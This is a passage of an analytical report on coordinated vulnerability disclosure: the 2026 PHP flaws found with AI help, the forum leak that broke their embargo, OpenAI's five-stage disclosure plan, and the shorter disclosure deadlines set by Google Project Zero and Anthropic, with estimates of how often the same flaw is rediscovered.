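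The developers suspected that someone might exploit the problem, but they knew of no way to do it. They worked out several possible fixes, but each had a serious drawback. Some would have broken existing websites or given attackers a new way to overload a server, while others needed changes to many add-ons that other people maintain. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the security team decided by consensus and could not agree on a fix, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls this a "structural failure" and says the team is moving towards majority decisions.

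Officials tried to fix the flaw found in 2024, although Greig (2026) writes in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that they took no action. For users, the result was the same. The team's hesitation is easier to understand because a fix that breaks thousands of websites is hard to justify when the attack may be impossible. The team needed evidence that the attack would work, which is a good reason for finders to send maintainers a full proof of concept even if nobody else gets one.

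### Patch the Planet

The evidence came from Patch the Planet, which OpenAI launched in June 2026 with the security firm Trail of Bits. Engineers first ask a project's maintainers what help they want, then use OpenAI's models to look for flaws and write fixes. Trail of Bits counted 64 proposed code changes and 51 issues from the first week. Its engineers checked every security finding by hand before passing it on, whereas Anthropic has sent most of its reports without outside review. OpenAI promised that maintainers would still decide which patches to release and how to handle disclosure.

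The June launch announcement was a small attention hazard. OpenAI said its researchers had confirmed 34 vulnerabilities in the FreeBSD operating system and found more than ten exploitable ones in Apple's Safari browser. It said many findings were still in the disclosure process and withheld their details. Attackers probably learned little from the names of such large products, but OpenAI could have made the same point about its models with totals alone.

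PHP joined the programme through the Foundation, and another security firm, Calif, began auditing the code on 30 July. On 11 August, a Calif researcher using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model reported a working attack based on the problem from 2024. OpenAI separately reported the same underlying problem that day. The two reports were not fully independent, since Calif was using OpenAI's model in OpenAI's programme. Wiz, which reported its findings on 24 August, is a better example of independent discovery.

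The Foundation had also scanned PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year. That scan apparently didn't reveal the full danger, since the Foundation credits the reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with doing so. One unsuccessful search by a powerful model is therefore weak evidence that attackers will also fail.

From 11 August, the fix was the top priority for everyone at the Foundation who worked on security, and they eventually worked nights and weekends on it. They had little spare capacity. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the team as a small group of volunteers and contractors. Between July and mid-October, the team also worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

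| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer notices the problem behind one of the flaws |
| 30 July 2026 | Calif begins its audit |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the problem, and Calif shows that an attack works |
| 24 August | Wiz reports further ways to attack |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports more |
| 17 October | Amazon records an exploitation attempt |
| 20 October, about 15:00 UTC | The flaws' catalogue numbers start circulating online, and PHP issues an urgent notice |
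| 21 October, 13:40 UTC | PHP releases the patches |
| 23 October | Another serious PHP flaw becomes public without a patch |
| 19 November | PHP fixes seven more critical flaws |

### How a forum user broke the embargo

The embargo held for ten weeks, until the two CVE numbers began to circulate online on the afternoon of 20 October. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the person responsible hadn't known of any restrictions on the information and admitted that the post had "clearly backfired".

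Accounts differ on how long before the planned release the leak occurred. The Foundation says two days, while Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, says one. PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026) says the patches came out a day early, which implies a planned date of 22 October and supports the Foundation's account. Poireault wrote on the morning of 21 October and may have been counting to the new release date.

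The Foundation's statement identifies no leaked details except the two catalogue numbers. A number reserved for an unpublished flaw normally leads to an empty entry, so an attacker can't use it to learn what the mistake is or where it is. It does confirm that the flaw exists, and anyone who learns that the flaw concerns PHP knows which code to search. The leak is therefore an attention hazard, but a milder one than the rumour Madhavapeddy gave his agents, which included the flaw's general subject.

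PHP released the patches 22 hours and 40 minutes after the numbers began to circulate. Calif's specialists had needed up to 12 days to produce their first report, although they had not known there was anything to find. Most attackers starting from the leak alone probably could not have built a working attack in time. Someone who already had a promising lead in PHP's code would have benefited more, because the leak was a reason to put that lead ahead of all other work.

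The urgent notice also helped attackers slightly by confirming the rumour. By then, withholding the notice would have given very little protection, and operators needed time to find their PHP servers and call in staff. PHP's maintainers roughly followed CERT/CC's advice to be ready to publish at any moment.

#### Did the terms travel with the message?

If the forum user's account is true, the information reached someone without its condition. A recipient may have passed on the facts without the terms, or the original message may not have stated the terms clearly. The user may also have seen the numbers somewhere that looked public. Vetting the official recipients more carefully would have helped only if one of them was careless.

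Common tools do little to help maintainers pass on disclosure terms. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) notes that GitHub's private security advisories have no field for an embargo or a disclosure date. A maintainer who adds someone to an advisory has to write the terms into the text and hope that the new person reads them.

Security teams often use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of standard labels that tell recipients how widely they may share a message. A label at the top of an email helps an honest recipient, but it has no effect once somebody copies two numbers into a chat, and a CVE number is short enough to remember. Syed and Khan's system, which ties approval to one exact text and one list of people, could refuse to send any message that lacks its terms, but it could not control what a recipient then typed elsewhere.

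A notifier could also leave the number out of early messages. Distributors need it to label their updates, but a hosting provider preparing staff for an urgent PHP release needs only a date. Omitting the number would make a leaked message look more like an ordinary rumour, though it would not prevent the leak.

### Websites go offline

On 21 October, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, according to Greig, who links to a post by Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency for roads and waterways. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) describes shutdowns worldwide. *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, switched off supporting services until it could patch them safely. The US National Security Agency issued an urgent warning, according to *How an OpenAI model exposed a flaw*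 (Jacobson, 2026).

Krazit writes that many sites went offline before the patches arrived. An operator can shut down a site knowing only that PHP is dangerous and that a fix is coming, so even a notice with no technical details can be enough for a complete defence. But a shutdown also makes the site unavailable, as some attacks would have. It makes sense for a site that holds sensitive records and can close for a day, but much less for one that people need in an emergency.

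Filtering traffic was an easier way to protect sites. OpenAI lists Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, among the partners that helped prepare protections before disclosure. Cloudflare can keep its filtering rules on its own servers, where attackers can't see them directly. But the rules protect only sites whose traffic passes through Cloudflare, and an attacker may find a variant of the attack that the rules miss.

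Attackers no longer needed the leak after PHP's announcement on 21 October, which contained or linked to technical details of the flaws, and the patches were public. Krazit's article links to a report in the same outlet that a proof of concept was available and attacks were starting. From then on, the danger came from the patch gap, which would have begun a day later if the embargo had held.

The best-documented damage is the downtime that occurred when operators deliberately took their services offline. A count of attacks would be a poor measure of successful break-ins, because attackers also try servers that are already patched or were never vulnerable. Successful break-ins can also take months to discover. It is therefore too early to conclude that the preparation prevented a disaster or that the flaws were less dangerous than people feared.

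#### More flaws within weeks

*PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that another PHP flaw that lets attackers run code became public on 23 October, two days after the emergency release. Its official fix was due on 19 November, leaving PHP users exposed to a publicly known flaw for 27 days. For the earlier October flaws, users had the benefit of two months of secret preparation.

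The publicity may have drawn researchers to PHP, as Copy Fail drew them to the Linux kernel in the spring. But two days is a short time to find a flaw, so whoever disclosed this one may have found it earlier. A project whose staff are exhausted from one emergency is poorly placed to handle another, so notifiers might keep some of the coalition's engineers available after the release.

PHP's November updates fixed seven critical flaws. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one of them existed because the October fix was incomplete. Operators who had rushed to install the October patches had to update again. In the weeks between the two updates, attackers could compare the October patch with the original code and look for what it had missed.

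### Did AI find the flaw before attackers did?

OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did, according to The Next Web. However, Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the patches and three days before the leak, so the forum post cannot have prompted it.

The two statements are compatible. Calif reported its attack on 11 August, 67 days before the attempt that Amazon recorded, so an AI-assisted team may well have found the flaw first and still not had it fixed before somebody tried to use it. The timing of the fix matters more to defenders, because an early discovery does not help a website owner if the attack arrives before the patch.

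A single attempt has several possible explanations. Attackers may have discovered the flaw themselves, or somebody inside the embargo may have passed on the details. It could have been a harmless test by one of the companies preparing protections, or a probe for something else that looked similar. Repeated attempts from a known criminal group would be much stronger evidence for the first two explanations.

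Earlier attacks could also have gone unnoticed. Until a security company knows what an attack looks like, it has no reason to pick those requests out of ordinary traffic, and many companies keep detailed records for only a limited time. The 17 October attempt is therefore only the earliest known attempt, as 7 July was only the earliest date Microsoft found for the SharePoint attacks.

A developer noticed one of the underlying problems in 2024, so it is incomplete to say that AI found the flaws. Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to prove that an attacker could exploit that problem. This proof was the more urgent contribution and is probably why a fix exists now, but a patient attacker with the same suspicion in 2024 could have pursued it too. OpenAI has a commercial interest in presenting the episode as a success for its models.

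An earlier case from Patch the Planet suggests caution about any claim to have found a flaw first. OpenAI found a flaw in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla patched it two days before a hacking contest in Berlin. Five of the six teams due to attack Firefox then withdrew. If they withdrew because they had relied on that flaw, as OpenAI implies, several groups had found it without telling Mozilla. The contest made this visible, but criminals don't announce it when a patch blocks their attack.

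### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI published its plan for future cases on the day of the PHP release. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) already covered how the company reports flaws to vendors and maintainers. The new plan is for critical flaws that affect many products at once, where distributors and service providers also need time to prepare. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out its five stages:

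1. **Confirm and fix.** Maintainers, researchers and technical partners check the flaw, assess its impact, and build and test a fix. They also use frontier models to look for ways around the patch and for related flaws.
2. **Give affected organisations a head start.** A distributor might adapt the fix to an older release, a hosting provider might test a temporary defence, and a security company might write filtering rules.
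3. **Bring in governments.**
4. **Widen the circle.** Once the fix and the disclosure plans are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, providers and operators.
5. **Support deployment.** After the release, the responders publish guidance and keep helping while operators install the patch.

OpenAI based these stages on the PHP response, so they naturally match what happened in August and September. The leak and the weeks after the release are a better test of them because nobody planned those events.

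Several teams confirmed the danger within two weeks, but the fix took until October and still left a critical flaw. A model can find weaknesses in a patch, but finding none doesn't prove that the patch is complete. The maintainers had also known for two years that the fixes they were choosing among were difficult. Losing one day to the leak probably made little difference to a fix they had been preparing for ten weeks.

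Early preparation seems to have been the strongest part of the plan. A company like Cloudflare can protect many sites with one change, so telling it early adds a lot of protection for each additional person who knows. A distributor can also test its packages before users rush to update. EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) describes how Ondřej Surý, a volunteer, prepared installable packages after PHP brought the release forward. If many servers depend on one volunteer's packages, a plan that gives him a full day to build them leaves no spare time if that day is lost.

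OpenAI and its partners told the White House's Super Intelligence Force, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the cybersecurity agency CISA and partners abroad about the PHP flaws. Officials can protect public websites and issue warnings that operators take seriously. But under the plan, governments learn of flaws before many of the companies that distribute or run the software. The experts who campaigned against Europe's reporting duty wanted a ban on using such reports for espionage, and Zorz's summary of OpenAI's plan mentions no such ban.

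#### The cost of widening the circle

The leak came in the last days before the release, when a notifier following the plan would have the largest number of people to trust. This does not prove that a late recipient caused it. Still, the invented leak rate used earlier, one leak per recipient every 5,000 days, helps to show what the fourth stage costs:

| Who knows, and for how long | Chance of at least one leak |
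|---|---|
| 20 organisations for 71 days | 25% |
| 500 organisations for 3 days | 26% |
| 500 organisations for 71 days | More than 99% |

Briefly notifying many organisations at the end of an embargo is about as likely to cause a leak as keeping a small core group informed throughout, but a leak at the end does less harm. If the PHP numbers had leaked in August, attackers would have had weeks to search while the maintainers were still choosing a fix. In October, the maintainers could have released a fix within a day. Waiting for a finished fix before telling hundreds of organisations therefore reduces the damage from a leak more than it reduces the chance of one.

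### Who hears early, and how much they hear

Under the plan, responders decide which organisations to notify early based on how much each does to protect others, how much time it would need to prepare, and whether it can keep secrets. They are supposed to apply the same criteria to comparable organisations, and the maintainers make the final decision.

Cloudflare is an easy choice by the first criterion. The choice is harder when the criteria conflict. A hospital group with old servers may need weeks to prepare, but it protects few people outside its own organisation and may have no procedure for keeping technical secrets. A volunteer who builds packages for thousands of servers protects many people but has no security department. If maintainers judge the ability to keep secrets by the size of a security staff, they will favour big companies, as happened with Meltdown.

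The promise to treat comparable organisations alike addresses CERT/CC's question about telling one service provider but not its competitor. It would be more convincing if outsiders could check it. OpenAI names Wiz and Cloudflare among its partners and refers to "others", so a rival filtering company can't tell whether anyone considered it. Publishing the full list during an embargo would show attackers whose systems to break into. Publishing it afterwards would carry much less risk and would let excluded companies ask why they were left out.

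Wiz is a special case because it found the flaws itself and would have known about them even if it had been left out. Including it gave the maintainers another team of researchers and gave Wiz a reason to keep quiet. The other companies cannot complain that OpenAI gave Wiz this advantage, though they may still object if finding a flaw becomes the surest way to get early notice of the fix.

Giving maintainers the final decision limits the laboratory's power over a project it doesn't own. But PHP's maintainers were already repairing the flaw, testing the repair and sorting through other reports. A team that busy will probably accept most of the names a large partner suggests. To have real control over the list, the maintainers would need someone with time to review it.

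#### Matching detail to the job

The plan gives participants different amounts of information depending on their work. Some receive only signs of attack to look for in network records, while others receive a working exploit. OpenAI acknowledges, as Moussouris did, that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability".

The leak gives this principle some support. In describing it, the Foundation mentions catalogue numbers but no exploit, so the information that first escaped was among the least useful to an attacker. This may have been luck rather than good design, because the person who leaked the numbers could have had the full report and mentioned only those.

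Minimal detail can also harm defenders, since an operator who receives only a date and a severity rating may shut down a server that was never vulnerable. A short list of affected versions and the steps to take on the day might be a better compromise for the final wide notice. It would reveal slightly more than the numbers did but could spare some operators an unnecessary shutdown.

### When the timetable should change

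Under the plan, responders reconsider the release date if attackers exploit the flaw, information about it leaks, a public patch reveals it, or slow repairs increase the danger to users. The PHP case involved three of these conditions.

After the leak, PHP moved its release forward and had patches out in less than 23 hours. According to the podcast, Daniel Scherzer, who had joined the Foundation the month before, pushed the changes at 6:30 in the morning after four hours' sleep. This was fast for a small team, but it suggests that the emergency release depended on a few tired people. A project could reduce that dependence by having a release ready to publish before it tells the wider circle. If the fix is not that far along, it is probably too early to tell hundreds of organisations.

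The exploitation attempt should also have prompted a review, if anyone recognised it at the time. It would have been a strong argument for releasing the patches early if Amazon identified it on 17 October, but it could not have changed anything if Amazon found it later in old records. This condition works only if the companies that can see attacks know what to look for and whom to tell. That is another reason to give large network operators early notice, even though each additional operator increases the risk of a leak.

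PHP's earlier delay shows why slow repair belongs on the list. Work on the problem had stalled repeatedly before August, and no outside partner could set a deadline or offer engineers. The plan would not have applied even if it had existed in 2024, because nobody had shown that the problem was critical. A maintainer who suspects a serious flaw but cannot prove it might therefore ask a laboratory to test for it, so that the plan would apply much sooner.

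Slow repairs may justify publishing so that users can protect themselves, but an incomplete fix is a reason to wait. The plan appears to leave open what responders should do when both apply. After the October leak, the maintainers had little choice but to release a fix, which later proved incomplete.

### The questions OpenAI left open

OpenAI asked maintainers, researchers and operators for advice on several points, including how long disclosure windows should be. PHP released its fix 71 days after the first demonstrated attack. A strict 30-day window would have ended on 10 September, before OpenAI sent its last report of new ways to attack, while a 90-day window would have lasted until 9 November. A shorter deadline might have forced the security team to choose a fix sooner, but it might also have led to a worse fix, and the one released in October was already incomplete.

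Wide early notice increases the risk of a leak, and the PHP leak is a reason to keep the notice period short, but not to abandon wide notice. The owners who closed their sites on 21 October could do so because they had some warning. Organisations with no warning would have begun looking for their PHP servers only after attackers had the patch.

OpenAI also asked how to fix older versions that no longer receive security updates. The October release covered PHP 8.2 to 8.5. Users of older versions must either upgrade, which can break a website, or rely on a distributor that adapts the fix. A notifier could give those distributors more time than others, because their work is harder and their customers have no official patch to install. But the notifier would then be sharing the fix earlier with companies that serve relatively few users, and their adapted patches would reveal the same flaw as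 the official ones.

#### Using a flaw to repair a machine

The most contentious question is whether governments or operators should exploit a vulnerability to patch systems that they own or are authorised to manage but no longer have administrative access to. Organisations lose passwords and lose touch with staff who knew how a server worked. If the server is still online, an attacker can use the flaw to take control of a machine that its owner can't administer. Using the same flaw to install the patch may be the quickest way to protect it.

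A partial precedent dates from April 2021, when the US Justice Department announced that a court had let the FBI delete attackers' files from hundreds of Exchange servers. The FBI acted on other people's machines, which goes further than what OpenAI asked about, but it did not install Microsoft's patches. Installing a patch through an exploit is riskier, because a mistake can stop the server, and no one with normal access is there to restart it. The operator also has to be certain that the machine is theirs, since its internet address may now belong to someone else.

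OpenAI also imagines permanent scanning of the whole internet that would either alert the owners of vulnerable sites or patch the sites directly. Warning owners who never read security advisories would be a real improvement over only publishing advisories. But a scan has to send data to every machine, including those of attackers, who can record it. A scanner that only checks version numbers would reveal little, but it would send false alarms to owners of servers whose distributor had fixed the flaw without changing the version number. A scanner that tests for the flaw directly would be more accurate, but it would give any attacker who received the test something close to a proof of concept.

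## Shorter disclosure deadlines at Google and Anthropic

In November 2026, soon after OpenAI asked how long disclosure windows should be, Google and Anthropic each announced shorter ones, arguing that AI has made it more likely that someone else will find a flaw before its fix is ready. Google's rules come from its Project Zero team, which had already changed what it makes public at the start of the window.

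### A public notice without the details

Since 29 July 2025, Project Zero has published a notice about a week after each private report. The notice lists the affected product, the company or project that received the report, the date of the report, and the date the deadline expires. It contains no technical details.

Willis (2025) announced this as a trial. He wanted to shorten the "upstream patch gap", his term for the time between a supplier finishing a fix and its customers building it into their own products. Project Zero had been studying chips and the software that controls them. A fix for these may pass through several companies before it reaches a phone.

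If Project Zero reported the flaw in Larch on 1 March, a phone maker that uses the library would see Larch on a public list by about 8 March, with a disclosure deadline of 30 May. The phone maker wouldn't know what was wrong, but it could ask Larch's maintainer when to expect a fix and keep some engineers free to test it.

Project Zero normally refuses to notify such companies privately. Project Zero (2019) explains that sharing reports under embargo had led to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about whom to include. A public notice avoids these problems because everyone, including attackers, gets the same information at the same time.

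That makes the notice an attention hazard by design. In a Hacker News discussion of the trial, *Project Zero* (2025), a developer who posts as woodruffw pointed out that a small, stable project may make fewer than ten changes in 90 days that could concern security. Anyone who had seen the notice could check each change as it appeared and would probably spot the fix at once. They could then start writing an exploit while downstream companies were still preparing their updates.

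Willis denied that the notices would help attackers, calling them "an alert, not a blueprint". He expected them to draw more public attention to unfixed flaws, and admitted they might be unwelcome noise for a vendor with no downstream customers to warn. Project Zero had earlier argued that all complex software has flaws, so an attacker learns nothing useful from hearing that someone has reported one in Android's media server, for example.

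This is convincing for a product as large as Android, but it doesn't answer woodruffw's objection that an attacker could learn from the notice that a fix is coming, then get the details from the fix itself. Project Zero could delay its notices for small projects until downstream companies had the fix, but by then the notices would be of little use to those companies.

Project Zero's public list of notices, *Reporting Transparency*, had 44 reports awaiting a fix on 3 November 2026. Apple had received 33 of them, and 25 of those gave the product as "Image Codecs", the code that reads picture files. One such notice reveals little, because attackers already know that this kind of code is a good place to look, but 25 suggest that a search there is likely to succeed. The label "Image Codecs" also comes closer to naming a feature than a product, which is the kind of hint CERT/CC warns against.

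Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the pressure on vendors but thought that notices with no indication of severity could cause needless panic. He also objected that Google isn't neutral, since it benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. The list is somewhat reassuring on this point, because five of the six reports that had passed their deadline without a fix by 3 November concerned Google's own Android software or Pixel phones.

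It is harder to tell whether the notices have helped users. The list has a column for the date the first known user's device received the fix, but the entry is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 closed reports. Project Zero can therefore show how quickly suppliers write fixes, but usually not how quickly those fixes reach users, the delay Willis hoped to shorten. Project Zero was still updating the list in November 2026, 15 months after the trial began.

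### Google's move from 90 days to 30

On 13 November 2026, Project Zero adopted a policy it calls "Full X". It publishes the details of a flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. X is currently 90 and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

Under the previous policy, which Willis (2021) introduced, a vendor had 90 days to release a patch. If it did so in time, Project Zero waited until 30 days after the patch to publish the details, so that users could install it. The new policy ends that wait. The table shows when the details become public under each policy.

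| Patch released | 2021 policy | Full 90 | Full 60 | Full 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30, before the patch |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 60, before the patch | Day 30, before the patch |

Some flaws will stay secret for longer at first, because a vendor that releases its patch before day 60 gets more time under Full 90 than under the old policy. By 2028, every vendor will get less time than the old policy gave.

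Silvanovich, who announced the change, argues that attackers now learn so much from a patch that the extra 30 days gave users "a false sense of secrecy". She also wanted rules that software could apply automatically. Project Zero finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it can no longer negotiate over each one. It will still track whether a vendor has fixed a flaw, but this won't affect the publication date.

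The new policy also abolishes the grace period, which gave a vendor up to 14 more days if a patch was nearly ready. Of 1,927 flaws reported between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period, and Project Zero published the other 60 without a patch. Without the grace period, and if vendors had worked at the same speed, it would have published 298 unpatched flaws, about five times as many. Some vendors would presumably have worked faster if they had known they could get no extension.

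A few exceptions remain. Google's general policy allows seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Project Zero may publish early if someone else has made the details public, and will publish early if the vendor asks. Silvanovich also allows for rare extensions like the one for Meltdown and Spectre, which lasted 216 days. By July 2025, Google had extended the deadline for only ten of 2,103 reports, which came from five episodes.

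#### Why the change is gradual

Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports. They worried mainly that cutting the deadline immediately would give attackers the details of unfixed flaws while vendors were still learning to work faster. They also warned that staff would fix flaws reported by Project Zero before more serious ones reported by other people. Some vendors might stop trying to meet a deadline that was plainly out of reach.

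Project Zero's own experience gives some support to the second warning. Project Zero has acknowledged that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline, and hoped this would even out as more researchers set deadlines. But if everyone sets a 30-day deadline, the deadline no longer helps a vendor decide what to fix first.

### Anthropic's deadlines for 2027

Three days after Google's announcement, Anthropic announced a larger cut to its disclosure deadlines. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it aims to publish after 30 days if they are of high or critical severity and after 45 days otherwise, instead of the current 90. The limit for flaws under active exploitation stays at seven days. Reports already open on 1 January keep their old deadlines.

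Anthropic has kept more discretion than Google. It may give a maintainer another 14 days if they ask and are making progress, or another seven if attackers are exploiting the flaw. It will agree a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure, and for flaws that can be fixed only by changing a technical standard.

If a maintainer doesn't answer, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) describes the coordinator as a third party that puts the finder in touch with the vendor. The coordinator will start earlier but have less time before publication. It currently has 60 days after escalation, but for a serious flaw in 2027, it will have 15 days to find someone responsible and get a fix from them.

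Once a patch exists, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, down from 45. It may publish sooner if the details are already public or would help defenders stop an attack, and later if the patch is unusually difficult to install or the software is very widely used.

Anthropic has excluded AI-discovered findings that no human has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner, its free scanning service for open-source projects. Zorz notes that Anthropic hasn't said which deadline applies to them. This could matter a great deal, because unreviewed findings are easy to produce in large numbers.

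### Where the two policies disagree

| | Project Zero | Anthropic, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Role of severity | None | 30 days for high and critical, 45 for the rest |
| Extra time for a slow fix | Only in rare cases | Often available on request |
| Wait after a patch | None beyond the original deadline | Generally 30 days |
| Limit on the number of reports | None stated | Agreed with the project before sending many |

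Silvanovich rejects severity as a basis for deadlines because it affects how much harm a flaw can do, not how likely attackers are to find it. This has some logic, since a serious flaw does more harm than a minor one both if attackers find it during a long embargo and if the finder publishes it before a fix exists. If severity increases both harms by the same proportion, the best publication date is the same for either flaw.

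The argument is weaker if attackers search harder for serious flaws, as they presumably do. It also depends on the vendor being able to work on every report at once. Project Zero says it reports only flaws of substantial severity, so it can ignore differences in severity more easily than Anthropic, which has sent thousands of reports to open-source projects and needs some way to rank them.

People can also disagree about severity. A maintainer who rates a flaw as medium instead of high gains 15 days, and Anthropic says it will generally accept the maintainer's rating. Even honest disagreements could change many deadlines. In one group of findings, Claude's and the maintainers' ratings differed enough to move about four in ten from the 30-day deadline to the 45-day one.

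The companies disagree more directly about whether waiting after a patch still protects anyone. *PoCEvolve* used a small 2024 model to work from patches and failed on about four in ten flaws. A full description of those flaws would still have helped an attacker with similar abilities, though there are probably fewer such cases with current models. Withholding the details also hurts defenders, who use them to write detection rules and check that a fix works. Project Zero has long argued that defenders usually can't put as much effort into studying a patch as attackers do.

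The wait is also too short for most organisations to finish patching. If they patch at a steady rate that matches Moody's median of 87 days, about 30% finish within 45 days and 21% within 30. Anthropic's wait probably keeps some less capable attackers away for a month, but most vulnerable machines will still be unpatched when it ends.

A fixed deadline is easy to check, and nobody can accuse Project Zero of favouring a vendor if every vendor gets the same number of days. A negotiable deadline can be adjusted to the circumstances, and Anthropic has better reasons to be flexible because the maintainers it contacts are often volunteers with many reports to handle. But a maintainer who expects an extension has less reason to hurry. Garrity also complained that the windows, extensions and exceptions in Anthropic's earlier policy sent mixed messages, and Anthropic then let some deadlines pass without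 publishing.

### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Both companies justify shorter deadlines by saying rediscovery has become more likely. In 2017, researchers tried to measure rediscovery and got very different results.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, examined just over 200 exploits that a private group had developed between 2002 and 2016. The median share of the underlying flaws that other people found and made public was 5.76% over a year and 0.87% over 90 days. On average, an exploit lasted 6.9 years before its flaw became public.

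A team at Harvard looked instead at reports to software makers and counted how often two people reported the same flaw. Their original abstract, reproduced in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (Schneier, 2017), put the rate at 15% to 20% within a year. For Android, it was 20% within 90 days.

That version mistakenly counted some duplicates for Google's Chrome browser that came from Google's automatic testing system finding the same flaw repeatedly, or from one person reporting it more than once. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a joint presentation by the two teams (Herr, Ablon and colleagues), gave an overall Harvard figure of 10.1%. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) checked the records by hand and settled on 12.7% in *Taking Stock*, with 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. The figure for OpenSSL was only 3.4%, but it was based on two duplicates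 among 57 flaws.

The studies' findings differ partly because they measured different things. The RAND data came from specialists who kept their exploits private, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that such people look for different flaws and use different methods than people who report what they find. The Harvard data came from people who examined popular products, often hoping for credit or a reward. Both studies miss anyone who finds a flaw and keeps quiet about it, as an attacker would.

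An AI laboratory's findings probably resemble the Harvard data more closely, since the laboratory searches popular software with tools that others can also use. Herr and colleagues observed that a widely available tool makes rediscovery by malicious people more likely. They were writing about programs that feed software random data, but the point applies at least as well to language models.

RAND's figure, spread evenly over 90 days, gives a rediscovery rate *r* of about 0.0001 a day, and the Harvard figure for Android gives about 0.0025. Of the two invented rates used earlier, 0.002 is therefore near the top of the 2017 range, and 0.02 is much higher than any rate either team found.

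#### What AI could change

Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws that current tools can find, and each search finds 50 of them at random. A second search then has a 5% chance of finding any particular flaw from the first. If ten other people search, the chance that at least one finds it is about 40%. AI raises these odds by making each search more thorough and letting more people search. People who use the same model may also tend to find the same flaws, which would raise the odds further.

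However, better models can also find flaws that nobody could find before. If the number of findable flaws rises from 1,000 to 6,000 and each search finds 300 instead of 50, each search still finds 5% of them, so two searches share no larger a proportion of their findings than before. Rediscovery would still increase with the number of searchers, but by less than one might expect from the growth in reports.

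#### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Anthropic says it is "seeing a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" but gives no figure. Silvanovich doesn't give one either, and Valsorda's argument about confidentiality includes no measurements.

Individual cases also support this. Wiz found the PHP flaws within weeks of OpenAI and Calif, and two people reported one of the Dirty Frag flaws nine hours apart. But people are more likely to write about such coincidences than about flaws that only one person found. According to Security Frontier, a blog, the security firm Aisle reproduced some of Anthropic's findings with older, cheaper public models. This suggests that people using other models could have found those flaws too, though a flaw is easier to find after someone has announced it.

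Garrity found that maintainers had already patched about 9% of published findings, which is the nearest thing to a rate. This is slightly below the Harvard figure from 2017, but the two are not really comparable, because Garrity counted only flaws that were already fixed and would have missed duplicate reports that were still pending. Even so, his count gives no sign of a large increase.

Rediscovery has probably become more common, at least for flaws that a widely available model can find. The size of the increase is unknown, but the companies are well placed to measure it, because a maintainer who receives a report usually knows whether someone else has already reported the same flaw. Anthropic, for example, could ask the maintainers it reports to and publish the monthly share of its reports that were duplicates.

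Herr and colleagues found that for Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries happened in the first month after the original report. If that is still true, a 30-day deadline comes too late to prevent most of them. The study could count only rediscoveries reported before the flaw became public, so it probably missed some later ones.

### The cost to maintainers and users

A shorter deadline protects people only if it produces a faster fix. Otherwise the finder publishes an unfixed flaw, and attackers who might never have found it can read about it.

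Project Zero's list of notices gives an idea of how much faster vendors would have to work. The table includes only 2026 reports that were old enough by 3 November to be judged against each limit. A few of the closed reports may be for bugs that the vendor declined to fix.

| Limit | Reports old enough | Closed within the limit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 84 | 18 | 21% |
| 60 days | 74 | 32 | 43% |
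| 90 days | 46 | 37 | 80% |

If vendors kept to this pace, Project Zero would publish more than half of its reports without a fix under Full 60, and about four in five under Full 30. Vendors will probably speed up, because deadlines have worked before. Project Zero says that many fixes took over six months before it set deadlines, and that one vendor's responses later became 40% faster over seven years. But vendors made those gains under a 90-day limit, and many now have far more reports to handle.

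The benefit of a shorter deadline depends heavily on the rediscovery rate, as a rough calculation shows. Take a flaw that a vendor would normally fix on day 60, and let *r* be the chance on any given day that an attacker finds it. Without an earlier deadline, the probability that the flaw stays unknown to attackers until the fix is (1 − *r*)^60. Suppose that a 30-day deadline makes the vendor finish on day 30 with probability *q*, and that otherwise the finder publishes the flaw unfixed. The probability is then *q* × (1 − *r*)^30, so the deadline improves the odds only if *q* is greater than (1 − *r*)^30.

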